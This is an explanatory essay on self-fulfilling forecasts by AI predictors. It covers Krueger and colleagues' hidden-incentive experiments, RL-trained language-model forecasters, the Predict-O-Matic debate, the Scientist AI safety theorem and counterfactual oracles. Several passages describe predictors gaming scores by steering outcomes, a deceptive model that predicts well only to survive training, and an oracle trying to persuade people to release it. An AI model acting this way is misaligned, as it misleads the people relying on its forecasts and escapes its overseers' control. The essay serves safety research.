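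Gradient training works against this by pulling the second copy's forecast of 60 per cent back towards 50. Given enough time, it would remove the difference between the copies, so the result depends on whether gradient training or the outer loop acts faster. A company runs an outer loop of this kind when it tests two versions of a recommender on separate groups of users and keeps the one with the better figures.

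Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran what they describe as the first published tests of whether a learning algorithm acts on such incentives, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a collision alarm causes a desirable shift when it makes drivers brake. The data of a crash-prediction model trained in summer also shift when it is used on snowy winter roads, but the weather causes that shift, not the model. The concept is broader than performative prediction because it also covers algorithms that choose actions.

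Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does it. "Present" corresponds to what the objective rewards, and "revealed" roughly to what training selects for. A learner can pursue an incentive in this sense without seeking anything, since the learner in one of their tests is a single number.

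### The two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two miniature environments modeled on unit tests, which software engineers use to check one small piece of code. Each environment has an intended way to do well and a hidden way that works by changing future data. A learner that uses the hidden way fails the test.

The first environment is a prediction problem with two targets. Both are random numbers with an average of zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other loses all its randomness in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now but makes a lower error possible in the next round.

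The second is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own move from the previous round, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a whole point. A learner that always defects averages −½, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The experimenters set the learner to count only the current round's reward, so it should defect. Cooperation would show that it was accepting less reward now to get more in later rounds.

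Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. This training was gradient descent on the squared error in the prediction problem and REINFORCE in the game. REINFORCE makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

The experimenters then added an outer loop of *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, although the loss and the rewards were unchanged. Failures were more common when the outer loop acted more often, because it had more chances to shape the population. They were also more common with more learners, because a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner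 for the outer loop to copy.

The outer loop looked only at rewards from the last round before each comparison, and learners failed even when it compared them after every round. Adding up rewards over many rounds therefore cannot explain why it favoured cooperation. To explain the result, Krueger and colleagues describe five copies that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. The table continues their example, with the outer loop overwriting the worst copy with the best after each round.

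| Round | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copies 3 to 5 | Outer loop's replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, ½ | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | copy 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | defects, −½ | defects, ½ | cooperate, 0 | copy 1 stays a defector |
| 3 | defects, −½ | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | copy 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | copy 1 stays a cooperator |
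| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | copy 2 becomes a cooperator |

Defecting raises a learner's reward for one round, and the learner is copied once. After that, both defectors' rewards are reduced by their own earlier moves, while the cooperators still get zero. A single round's reward is therefore strong evidence of a learner's past behaviour, because a learner that cooperates now has probably been cooperating for a while.

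In a control experiment, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over one or more rounds. Learners then failed only when the total covered more than one round. An outer loop can thus reward influence either by counting later rewards or through the correlation between a learner's present and past behaviour.

Evan Hubinger later wrote code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment. In later discussion, alignment researchers concluded that anyone who relies on a learner being short-sighted for safety needs a rigorous argument that it is.

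These learners were tiny, and the experimenters designed the environments so that influence would be easy to discover. The tests are good evidence that adding an outer loop can change what training selects for even when the objective stays the same, but they can't show how often this happens in practice.

### A simulated news recommender

In a third experiment, closer to a real product, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each visitor would click, and the site used that prediction to choose the article at the top of the page. Users of the visitor's type then became more interested in that kind of article, and they became more or less likely to return depending on how much it already interested them.

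The site's audience therefore changed whatever the training method, and the researchers measured whether population-based training made it change more. They ran 20 trials with 20 networks each, with and without this outer loop, which compared the networks' accuracy every ten steps.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user.

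Faster learning alone might explain faster change, so the researchers also compared networks at the same level of accuracy. The outer loop was associated with less change in the audience than ordinary training below about 60 per cent accuracy, and with more change above it, which suggests that only fairly strong predictors benefited from changing their audience. The pattern held as long as the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. A recommender could plausibly narrow its audience this way, but the simulated users follow simple invented rules, and the experiment included no data from a real site.

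### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to remove the incentive. Several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy after each step. If a learner gives up some reward to make the next step easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Under population-based training, this hurts the first learner because it helps a competitor.

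In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception occurred when the population had only ten learners and the outer loop compared them after every round. Those learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

Swapping didn't work in the news simulation. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the audience changed, and without it, swapping mostly made learning harder. The copies of the site had developed different audiences, so a prediction that suited one might not suit another. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable there.

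The method also needs several similar environments that don't affect one another. A bread forecaster could rotate between bakeries in distant towns, but a forecaster of a national election has only one election. Even where swapping is possible, it removes only benefits that arrive in later rounds. If a forecast of a bank run causes the run, the forecaster gets the higher score before it moves on.

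### Learning by trial and error

Some methods use neither gradients nor an outer loop. In one form of *Q-learning*, the learner keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. Krueger and colleagues tested it on the prisoner's dilemma, again counting only the current round's reward, with the learner choosing at random a tenth of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner came to cooperate most of the time, and this behaviour still appeared in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

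Cooperation looked better to the learner because it compared the average rewards of the two moves. Since it mostly repeated its last move, most of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defections followed defection and earned −½. It never made the fair comparison, between cooperating and defecting after the same previous move. To get this result, the researchers had to start the learner after a cooperative move and give it one artificial memory of a bad defection. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. Context swapping prevented the failure in every run.

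REINFORCE passed the same test, but this is little evidence that it would avoid self-fulfilling forecasts. In the unit tests, influence raises the reward in a later round, so training on the current reward alone doesn't encourage it. A self-fulfilling forecast improves its own score, so training can favour it even when future rewards are given no weight.

Algorithms like REINFORCE update a model by gradients, but they estimate the gradient from the scores that the model's actual outputs received, and those scores include any effect the outputs had on the outcome. Whether premise 4 holds therefore depends less on whether a method uses gradients than on whether each forecast is scored on the outcome it produced.

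### How developers train language-model forecasters

Developers now train language models to forecast events using *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. In a common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at a question, each ending in a forecast. Once the outcome is known, training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If the model made its forecasts in public, this training could in principle reward it for influencing outcomes.

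Nearly all the published training uses events that are already over. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports training on 100,000 historical questions, 90,000 of them synthetic. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the model trained on about 10,000 questions whose answers the developers knew but the model didn't. The newest projects also let the model search for its own evidence, but only in past material. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) limits searches to material published before each question's cutoff and trains the model on more than 2,100 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket.

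*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) replays 1,028 settled events from the same site. The model forecasts each event on several dates, and on each date it can search only the news available by then. Training lowered its Brier score (lower is better) from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of later events. Because the training events were already settled, none of the model's forecasts during training could have changed the outcomes it learned from.

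*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes its outcomes as "independent of the model". In its 5,120 training examples, the model makes forecasts as of dates between July 2024 and January 2025. A separate language model with access to later news, but not to the forecasts, determines what happened. A judge with access to the forecasts might favour them in doubtful cases, which would give the forecasting model another way to improve its score. Turtel and colleagues say they did not evaluate feedback loops after deployment.

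*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the system closest to live training. Every evening, the system gives a model 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. It stores the forecasts, looks up the answers the following evening and updates the model. Three small open models generally became more accurate over eight days of training.

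These events were still unresolved when the models made their forecasts, so influence was logically possible. But no step in the training loop has anyone act on the forecasts, and the models' only tool was web search. Storing a forecast of the temperature in Dallas does not change the temperature. Even when a question is about people's behaviour, a forecast that nobody reads does not affect the outcome, so the response function is flat.

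GRPO would also weaken the incentive if someone did publish the forecasts, because it scores all the attempts at a question on the same outcome. Suppose the newspaper's model makes two attempts, 60 and 70 per cent, and the newspaper prints 70. The true chance of a run becomes 71.8 per cent, and the higher forecast scores about 0.027 better on average under the quadratic rule. If the newspaper instead printed each forecast in a different town and scored it there, the gap would be about 0.074. When the attempts share an outcome, making the run more predictable raises both scores, so most of the benefit disappears when training compares them.

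The theory behind these methods assumes, as McCarthy did explicitly in 1956, that forecasts don't affect the outcome. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average score preserves the incentive for honest reporting if the sampled forecasts are independent of the outcome. They also show that one common version of GRPO, which divides each score by the spread of scores within the group, can distort forecasts even when this condition holds. If the scores vary twice as much when an event happens as when it doesn't, a model that should report 70 per cent is pulled towards about 54 per cent. Dropping the division improved the probabilities and left the model's choice of the most likely outcome about as accurate as before. The distortion doesn't depend on forecasts influencing outcomes, but if people later acted on the forecasts, a bias like this could help determine where a feedback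 loop settles.

The company UniPat says in a press release that anyone can look up its EchoZ model's forecasts and their results. It also says that it grades the model's reasoning during training without waiting for outcomes. If so, influencing an outcome would not directly raise the model's grade.

Public tournaments score bots on forecasts made while events are still undecided, and those scores could influence later models. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026) describes four quarterly contests between bots and professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus, and advises developers to use a current frontier model because the choice of model affected the bots' results most. Developers who follow such advice select models partly on live scores, as an outer loop does. But the bots in these contests answer the same questions, so a bot that made an event easier to predict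 would also help its rivals.

None of these projects reports a deployed forecaster learning to influence the outcomes it is scored on. This is only weak evidence that such learning wouldn't happen, because the models had almost no opportunity for it during training. They learned to forecast without influence, but may later have some. In *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a developer who trained a forecaster on a reconstructed past had seen no evidence that the model could tell it was in the past. Some of its data tools looked identical to the live versions. A model that can't tell the two settings apart will presumably forecast the same way when people start acting on its forecasts.

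## Whether a trained predictor takes its own effects into account

Once a newspaper prints the forecasts of a model trained only on settled events, the model's behaviour depends on what it learned to do in training, and its scores are weak evidence of that. One model might estimate the chance of a bank run and report it. Another might compare all the figures it could give and choose the one with the best expected score. Both give the same answers on old records, where honest reporting scores best. Training is *underspecified* in such cases because several models fit the data equally well and behave differently only in situations the data do not include.

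Rubi and Johannes call a predictor *consequence-blind* if it chooses its prediction without taking the prediction's effects into account, and *consequence-aware* if it does take them into account. A consequence-blind predictor may have detailed information about how readers react to forecasts, but it doesn't treat the forecast it is about to make as the one readers will see.

A predictor that takes its own influence into account can be causal or acausal. A *causal* predictor considers what its output will cause and treats everything else as fixed. An *acausal* predictor also considers what its output indicates about other predictors. For example, an identical copy given the same question will give the same answer, so an acausal predictor chooses its answer as if it were choosing for both.

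### One question, three answers

An invented example shows how the three differ. Two newspapers use identical copies of a model, and each prints its copy's forecast for the same ballot measure on the same morning. If the papers print *p* and *r*, the true chance that the measure passes is 0.56 + 0.1*p* + 0.1*r*. When both print the same figure, the formula reduces to the pollster's response function from the earlier ballot example, so the only accurate forecast is 70 per cent. Both papers have printed 70 per cent for similar measures for years. The scores are averages under the quadratic rule.

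| Predictor | What it treats as fixed | Forecast | True chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence-blind | Both papers' forecasts | 70% | 70% | 0.580 |
| Causal | The other paper's forecast | 72.9% | 70.6% | 0.584 |
| Acausal | Neither forecast | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.585 |

The blind predictor assumes both papers will print the usual figure and reports the resulting chance. The causal predictor exaggerates a little, because its own forecast makes the result slightly more predictable. It takes into account that the other copy will exaggerate too, but doesn't count that as an effect of its own choice. The acausal predictor treats the two forecasts as moving together, which doubles the influence it counts as its own, so it exaggerates more.

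Blindness removes the predictor's reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. The blind predictor is accurate here only because it is right about what the papers will print. If it expected both to print 50 per cent, it would forecast 66 per cent, and the true chance would be 69.2 per cent.

### Why blindness may not arise by default

Rubi and Johannes think a predictor that is blind to both kinds of influence would be safest but is "unlikely to arise by default". Training on past records doesn't favour it over an aware predictor. Keeping a model ignorant of its influence is also difficult. Developers would have to remove particular facts from the model, which could make it perform worse, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it couldn't infer its influence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". Rubi and Johannes hope that training will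 at least produce causal predictors instead of acausal ones, but a capable acausal predictor would behave exactly like a causal one on past records.

They also give a reason for optimism. Suppose a question has two fixed points, one where outcome A has an 80 per cent chance and one where it has a 30 per cent chance. A model that maximises its expected score announces 80 per cent, because the outcome is more predictable at that fixed point. A model that truthfully reports its estimates has no preference between the two, so something else must determine which one it announces. Both models must estimate the probabilities, but the maximiser must also calculate which report would score best. In training that extra calculation never changes the answer, so a learning method that favours simple models should tend to leave it out. This is a decent argument that the model won't search for self-fulfilling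 predictions that score well. It doesn't show that the model will ignore its own effects, and even a truthful model has to announce one of the two figures and so help to bring it about.

Past records also leave open whether a model tries to be accurate on each question separately or across many. After forecasting a bank run, a model might use its answers to later questions to help cause one, so that its forecast turns out to be accurate. It might maximise its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever get, and so steer people towards asking many easy ones. Or it might minimise its total error, in which case it would do best if people stopped asking. Rubi and Johannes call a predictor *myopic* if it considers each prediction in isolation. They find it plausible that ordinary training produces myopic predictors, but know of no way to check.

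Hubinger and colleagues add that consequence-blindness is hard even to define, because a prediction can affect its own outcome by many routes. The people who asked may react to it, other AI systems may act on a guess about what the model will answer, and the answer may change which questions people ask next. A model could be blind to some of these routes but not others. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers could control which decision theory a model learns, and aren't sure that a decision theory is the right way to describe how a predictor relates to its predictions.

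### A predictor with no special model of itself

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a reply to Demski's story about the Predict-O-Matic, argued that an ordinary predictor would be blind to its own effects without any special effort to make it so. A *dualist* predictor, in his sense, has no special model of itself. Its picture of the world may include a machine that makes accurate forecasts, but it does not identify that machine as itself. If its training data describe its own past behaviour, it looks for patterns in them as it would in any other data.

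Maxwell argued in part that a model can't use its own answer as an input, because it hasn't produced the answer yet. He compared the model with a stock analyst who thinks Acme's shares will still be overpriced in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that investors will read his column and sell, which would make the prediction wrong, so he looks for a prediction that will still be true after people have read it. Maxwell pointed out that a program that only predicts doesn't perform this extra step.

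He also considered what would happen if the next forecast mattered so much that the model tried to simulate itself making it. The simulated model would also simulate itself, and so on endlessly. The model would either never finish or fall back on a rough description of itself, such as "it has a history of making gloomy forecasts that come true". It might then make a gloomy forecast, but it wouldn't have selected that forecast for being self-fulfilling. Maxwell offered $100 for a clear explanation of what could go wrong.

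In the comments on Maxwell's post, Evan Hubinger objected that training favours a sense of self because learning methods favour simple models. Once the training data contain enough information about the model, he argued, the model needs both the machinery that makes its predictions and a description of that machinery. Storing the same information twice is wasteful, so training should merge the two. Maxwell answered that training data seldom describe the model being trained. He added that using one piece of machinery for two purposes does not mean recognising them as the same thing, just as someone can expect every stapler to work like the last one without believing that there is only one stapler.

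They didn't reach agreement. If Hubinger is right, a predictor would be good at guessing its own forecasts, which is most of what it needs to account for their effects. Choosing forecasts to bring about those effects would still require a further step.

Lukas Finnveden argued that whether a model takes its own effects into account depends on where its training data come from. If developers publish each forecast and score it on what happens next, models that understand their own influence will outperform dualist ones. Maxwell replied that this sounded like reinforcement learning, and that he had meant training on a fixed data set. Finnveden accepted that a model trained on fixed data and then frozen would probably remain dualist.

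### Self-fulfilling forecasts without self-awareness

Other commenters accepted that the predictor has no sense of self, but showed how it might make self-fulfilling predictions anyway.

Vanessa Kosoy described a predictor that learns how often outcomes A and B occur and draws its forecasts in those proportions. A forecast of B always comes true and a forecast of A comes true 99 per cent of the time, but the predictor assumes that its forecasts have no effect. B therefore occurs slightly more often in each round than the predictor forecast, and in the long run the predictor forecasts only B. If it started with equal proportions and matched the latest frequencies each time, A would fall below 5 per cent after about 230 rounds.

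Demski gave the example of a person who often asks the predictor what they will do and then tends to do what it predicts. The forecasts make the person's behaviour more regular, the predictor learns the pattern, and its next forecasts reinforce it. They reach a fixed point this way, although neither is looking for one. Demski added that a predictor able to foresee this process might predict its end point from the start.

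The prize went to a commenter called Bunthut, who showed how a predictor's mistaken belief about itself could come true. Suppose the predictor is a metal box on someone's desk, and it believes that "the metal box on your desk" always gives whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The box's owner asks how likely her digital records are to survive for a century. A low figure would persuade her to rely on paper, which needs paperclips, so the predictor concludes that the box will announce the lowest figure that would prove correct if announced. It therefore gives that figure as its honest answer. The predictor has no goal involving paperclips, but it behaves as if it had one because it believes that the box does.

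Maxwell largely conceded the point in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, which describes three more routes to a fixed point:

- The model believes that some forecaster is always right. It drafts a story about the future in which that forecaster announces X, notices that announcing X would lead to something else, and changes the announcement to match. It keeps revising until the forecast and the outcome agree.
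- The model simulates itself simulating itself, until one of the inner copies runs out of computing power. The copy outside that one predicts what would follow the failed forecast, the next copy predicts what would follow that prediction, and each layer comes a step closer to a fixed point.
- People ask the same question repeatedly, and each time the model learns what it said before and how they are likely to respond.

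The second route repeats the newspaper's yearly retraining inside a single calculation. If the innermost copy forecasts a 70 per cent chance of a bank run, twelve more layers raise the forecast to about 89 per cent before the newspaper prints anything.

None of these routes requires the model to recognise itself. Two predictors with no self-knowledge could reach a fixed point together if each learned the other's forecast. It is unclear how often real models would do any of this. According to a comment under the follow-up, the first process might stall if making one part of the story more plausible made another part less plausible.

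The exchange weakens the case that a predictor is safe if it is blind to its own effects. Such a predictor doesn't search for the self-fulfilling prediction that would score best, but the way it calculates may still lead it to a self-fulfilling prediction that nobody chose.

### Prediction as a simple goal

Hubinger and colleagues worry that training might also produce a *deceptive* model, which predicts well only so that it can survive training and later pursue a different goal. They argue that this is less likely when the training goal is prediction than when it is something more complicated.

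Hubinger and colleagues compare how much information a model must store about its goal, given that it already has a good model of the world. To satisfy human preferences, it must store either the preferences themselves or a way of locating them in its model of the world. For predicting the next token, nearly all the difficulty lies in modelling the world, and the goal of minimising the loss adds very little information. A deceptive model with a simple goal of its own therefore has less of an advantage when the training goal is prediction. Pretraining also doesn't directly reward plans whose benefits come later, and at first, information about what the model is does little to improve its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to change, because information about how the model fits into the world can improve its predictions of some texts, such as papers about machine learning.

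The model must also learn how events in the world became training text, which Hubinger and colleagues compare to learning how a camera works. It could extend that knowledge to new situations in many ways, and storing the right one makes the goal of prediction less simple than it looks.

This argument is a reason to expect a trained model to predict rather than pursue a hidden goal, but not a reason to expect it to ignore the effects of its predictions. "Minimise the loss" is about as short an instruction as "report what you expect", and a model that followed the first would choose forecasts for their effects whenever those effects could lower its loss. Rubi and Johannes's point about unnecessary calculation gives some reason to expect a model to follow the second, but this advantage is smaller than the one prediction has over a complicated goal.

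Even a model that ignores the direct effects of its answers can run into self-reference. It may have to predict a world full of other models, some of which are predicting it. If it expects similar models to answer as it does, it can predict best by giving an answer that would be self-fulfilling for all of them, like the acausal predictor in the ballot example. A model's existence is also information about the world. If asked about the months before its developers built it, a model might treat its own creation as given and predict only events that lead up to it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that there seems to be no clean way to make a model ignore every such situation.

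### The Scientist AI Predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to settle whether a predictor takes its own effects into account through the design of its training. Their Predictor is part of Scientist AI, a proposed system that the Montréal nonprofit LawZero is developing. Given a statement *y* and context *x*, it returns a probability, *Q(y | x)*, which is meant to match a *Bayesian posterior*, *P*ₙ. The posterior comes from taking a *prior*, *P*₀, which assigns a probability to every way the world could be, ruling out those that conflict with a fixed data set, *D*ₙ, and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

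Before training, software rewrites the data so that "someone claimed X" and "X is true" are separate statements. A threat in an old email then becomes a fact about its writer that the Predictor has to explain, rather than text to imitate. A separate program, the *Scaffold*, decides which answers to release, using the Predictor as a *Guardrail* to estimate how much harm each release might do.

The central rule is that the training objective, the updates to the model and the choice between saved versions of it may not depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers once people use them, whether those effects are observed, predicted or desired. The rule therefore forbids the outer loops that led Krueger and colleagues' learners to exploit their influence, and it would stop the newspaper chain from installing whichever program scored best after publication. Bengio and colleagues also require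 that no training signal pass back through a released prediction, a requirement that ordinary gradient training meets by default.

The Predictor would still learn about its own influence. Developers would train it to answer questions such as how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper printed a forecast of 30 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts change outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. These results would supply the kind of example that Rubi and Johannes found missing from past records. The Predictor would treat its effects as facts about the world, but wouldn't use them to choose its answers.

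### Consequence shuffling

Bengio and colleagues state this property mathematically by asking whether a predictor treats equivalent futures equally. Their Definition 5.1 introduces the *consequence shuffle*, *σ*, which swaps possible worlds for one another while leaving the past unchanged and preserving the prior probability of every event.

For example, suppose a fair coin will decide which of two identical towns gets a new hospital. One shuffle swaps heads with tails and swaps the two towns in everything that happens afterwards. Other shuffles rearrange the random events that will affect the future, or swap fixed points with the same prior probability.

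Definition 5.2 then defines *consequence-invariance* for three things:

- A predictor is invariant if *Q(y | x)* = *Q(σy | σx)* for every shuffle and every question it can answer. In the example, it gives each town the same chance of getting the hospital.
- A training objective is invariant if it gives a predictor and its shuffled version the same loss.
- A training process is invariant if it is as likely to turn one predictor into another as to turn the shuffled version of the first into the shuffled version of the second.

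An objective that rewarded the Predictor for getting the hospital built in the northern town would fail this test, because swapping the towns would change the loss. Bengio and colleagues require the objective and the training process to be invariant. They don't require this of every predictor produced during training, since a partly trained model may make asymmetric mistakes by accident.

They prove in Proposition 5.3 that the Bayesian posterior is invariant. The proof takes one line:

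*P*ₙ(*σy* | *σx*) = *P*₀(*σy*, *σx*, *D*ₙ) / *P*₀(*σx*, *D*ₙ) = *P*₀(*y*, *x*, *D*ₙ) / *P*₀(*x*, *D*ₙ) = *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*).

The first and last steps use the definition of conditional probability. The middle step works because the shuffle doesn't change the past, which contains the data, or the prior probability of anything.

Invariance is a weak condition, since even a predictor that answers 50 per cent to everything satisfies it. The condition also doesn't restrict futures that the past already makes unequal. If one bank's accounts are sound and another's aren't, no shuffle can simply swap their prospects.

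One of the paper's examples shows that this still allows many self-fulfilling forecasts. A marker moves one step left or right along a line in each round, and the announced chance of a step to the right becomes the true chance, provided that it is between 25 and 75 per cent. Every forecast in that range is therefore a fixed point, accurate because the predictor announced it. The situation is symmetrical about zero, so an invariant predictor that announces 70 per cent when the marker is at 3 must announce 30 per cent when it is at −3. It therefore can't steer the marker to 5 from both sides of zero. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the marker to zero, because the symmetry leaves zero unchanged. By the same reasoning, it could push the marker away from zero in both directions.

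### The safety theorem

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the Guardrail would make a harmful event *H*, which the designers choose, more likely by more than a set margin than using a system that never answers. The probability of *H* is calculated under the exact posterior. The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces such a predictor.

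They divide predictors into *loss bands*, groups whose training losses are about equal. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. *C*_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. At every step of training, Theorem 5.26 then gives

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that share by no more than a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof applies the two limits to each band and averages over the bands. The difficulty lies in the assumptions behind the wider safety argument:

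| Assumption | What it requires | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| No large enrichment | *C*_bad is finite, and training never reaches predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start | An argument that training has no signal pointing towards danger |
| Sparsity | *R*_shell is very small | An argument that serious harm needs many coordinated errors |
| Honest target | The exact posterior is the only predictor with zero loss | A requirement on the design |
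| Consequence-invariant training | Effects of released answers never guide training | A requirement on the design, hard to verify from behaviour |
| Safety coverage | Training gives enough weight to questions about harm | A requirement on the design |
| Neutral inputs | Nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer events | An assumption |
| Adequate Guardrail | A system using the exact posterior would itself be safe enough | An assumption to check for each use |

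The inequality requires only the first assumption. If *C*_bad is finite but enormous, the limit can exceed one, in which case it guarantees nothing. The case for sparsity is intuitive, but Bengio and colleagues haven't established it for any particular harm. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could cause severe harm only if the Guardrail made 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If one predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made them all would be 10^−20,000. They present this as an illustration, since real errors tend to have common causes. Experiments could refute the sparsity assumption by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failure to find any wouldn't confirm it. The paper doesn't test any of this on a trained model.

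LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee. It also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of hidden goals, but accuracy alone doesn't show which of the newspaper's forecasts, 10 or 90 per cent, is safer.

### When the answer depends on the announcement

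Bengio and colleagues handle such questions by separating the prediction from the decision to release it. For any figure *q* that the system might announce, the Predictor estimates the chance of the event if it does so. There is only one correct posterior answer for each *q*, even if the event itself has several fixed points. Together, these answers amount to an estimate of the response function. The Scaffold then looks for a figure that satisfies

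*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*q*)),

where do(*q*) means that the system announces *q*. This is the familiar condition *f(p)* = *p*, with the Predictor's estimate in place of the true chance. The paper states plainly that "several such fixed points may exist, or none at all".

For the bank, the candidates are still 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The Scaffold has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm. It will print 10 if the designers have listed bank runs as a harm. The Guardrail can also block 90, because printing it raises the chance of a run to 90 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing 10 adds no risk. If the designers forgot to list bank runs, neither safeguard would favour 10 over 90.

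This arrangement moves the choice between self-fulfilling prophecies out of the trained model, where nobody can inspect it, and into a program that people write. This is an improvement, but somebody now has to decide which outcome is better for each such question. Researchers had hoped to avoid that decision by building a system that only makes predictions.

When no fixed point exists, the paper allows the Scaffold to announce the figure that comes closest to being correct. In the Covid-19 example, where the government prevents any wave forecast with a probability above 50 per cent, that figure is 50 per cent. The government then does nothing and the wave arrives, so the forecast is wrong by 50 points. A forecast of 51 per cent would have been wrong by 51 points, but it would have prevented the wave. Unless the designers add an overriding criterion, the rule therefore leads to the worse outcome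 because its error is one point smaller.

The safety theorem offers little protection against a single damaging forecast. Its argument for sparsity applies to harms that require many coordinated errors, but one headline may be enough to cause a bank run. The paper also excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes. The theorem covers only a single Predictor, so it doesn't address forecasters that react to one another, as in Maxwell's follow-up.

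Developers can also reintroduce feedback when they train the next model. The rule forbids them from using the effects of a release to train the current Predictor, but lets them record those effects as ordinary observations for a later one. If the records include what the newspaper printed, the new Predictor can learn that runs are common after a forecast of 90 per cent, without concluding that they would be common without the forecast. But like any record of a single model's forecasts, these records don't directly show how depositors would react to figures the newspaper has never printed.

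The Guardrail's comparison also depends on what would happen if the system gave no answer. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice, and say that cases where withholding one is also risky need a separate analysis. For example, if a newspaper has printed the chance of a bank run every week for years and then omits it, depositors may find the omission more alarming than any number.

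## Asking about a world in which the prediction is not read

If a newspaper withholds its forecast about a bank, it can see what happens to the bank when nobody has read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke based a scoring scheme on this idea in 2017. Their *counterfactual oracle* answers every question but is scored only on answers that nobody reads. Published answers can still change the world, but those changes never affect the oracle's score.

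The scheme handles each question in five steps:

1. The developers ask about something a machine can check later, such as whether a certain bank will suffer a run this year.
2. The oracle gives its answer.
3. A lottery that the oracle can't influence decides whether anyone will read the answer. There is a small chance, *h*, that it hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an *erasure*.
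4. If the lottery doesn't hide the answer, the developers give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If the lottery hides the answer, an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

### Why influence earns nothing

Let *q*₀ be the chance of a run when nobody reads the forecast. An oracle that reports *p* then has an expected reward of

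(1 − *h*) × 0 + *h* × *S(p, q*₀*)* = *h* × *S(p, q*₀*)*.

When the newspaper scored its published forecasts, the average score was *S(p, f(p))*, so changing the report also changed the true chance. Here nobody reads the scored reports, so the true chance is *q*₀ whatever the oracle reports. McCarthy's assumption that the forecast can't affect the event holds again, and a strictly proper rule gives the highest average score for reporting *q*₀.

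The table compares the two ways of scoring under the quadratic rule, assuming that the chance of a run is 10 per cent without a forecast and that the lottery hides one answer in a hundred.

| Forecast | Average score when the newspaper prints and scores every forecast | Average reward when it scores only hidden forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.820 | 0.0082 |
| 90% | 0.820 | −0.0046 |
| 100% | 0.892 | −0.0080 |

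If *h* were zero, every figure in the last column would be zero, and the oracle would have no reason to manipulate anyone or to be right. Any *h* above zero ranks the predictions in the same order, because it multiplies every score by the same amount.

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the scheme for their worst-case oracle, which tries to get people to release it. A message that persuades them gets no reward, because the developers shut the oracle down before anyone reads the message. This works only if the oracle optimizes nothing beyond its current reward and can't tamper with the automated judge. Tampering would be hard to detect, because checking a hidden answer for signs of it means reading the answer. The scheme also doesn't block harmful messages that the oracle produces by accident, for instance early in training, when it is still choosing answers at random.

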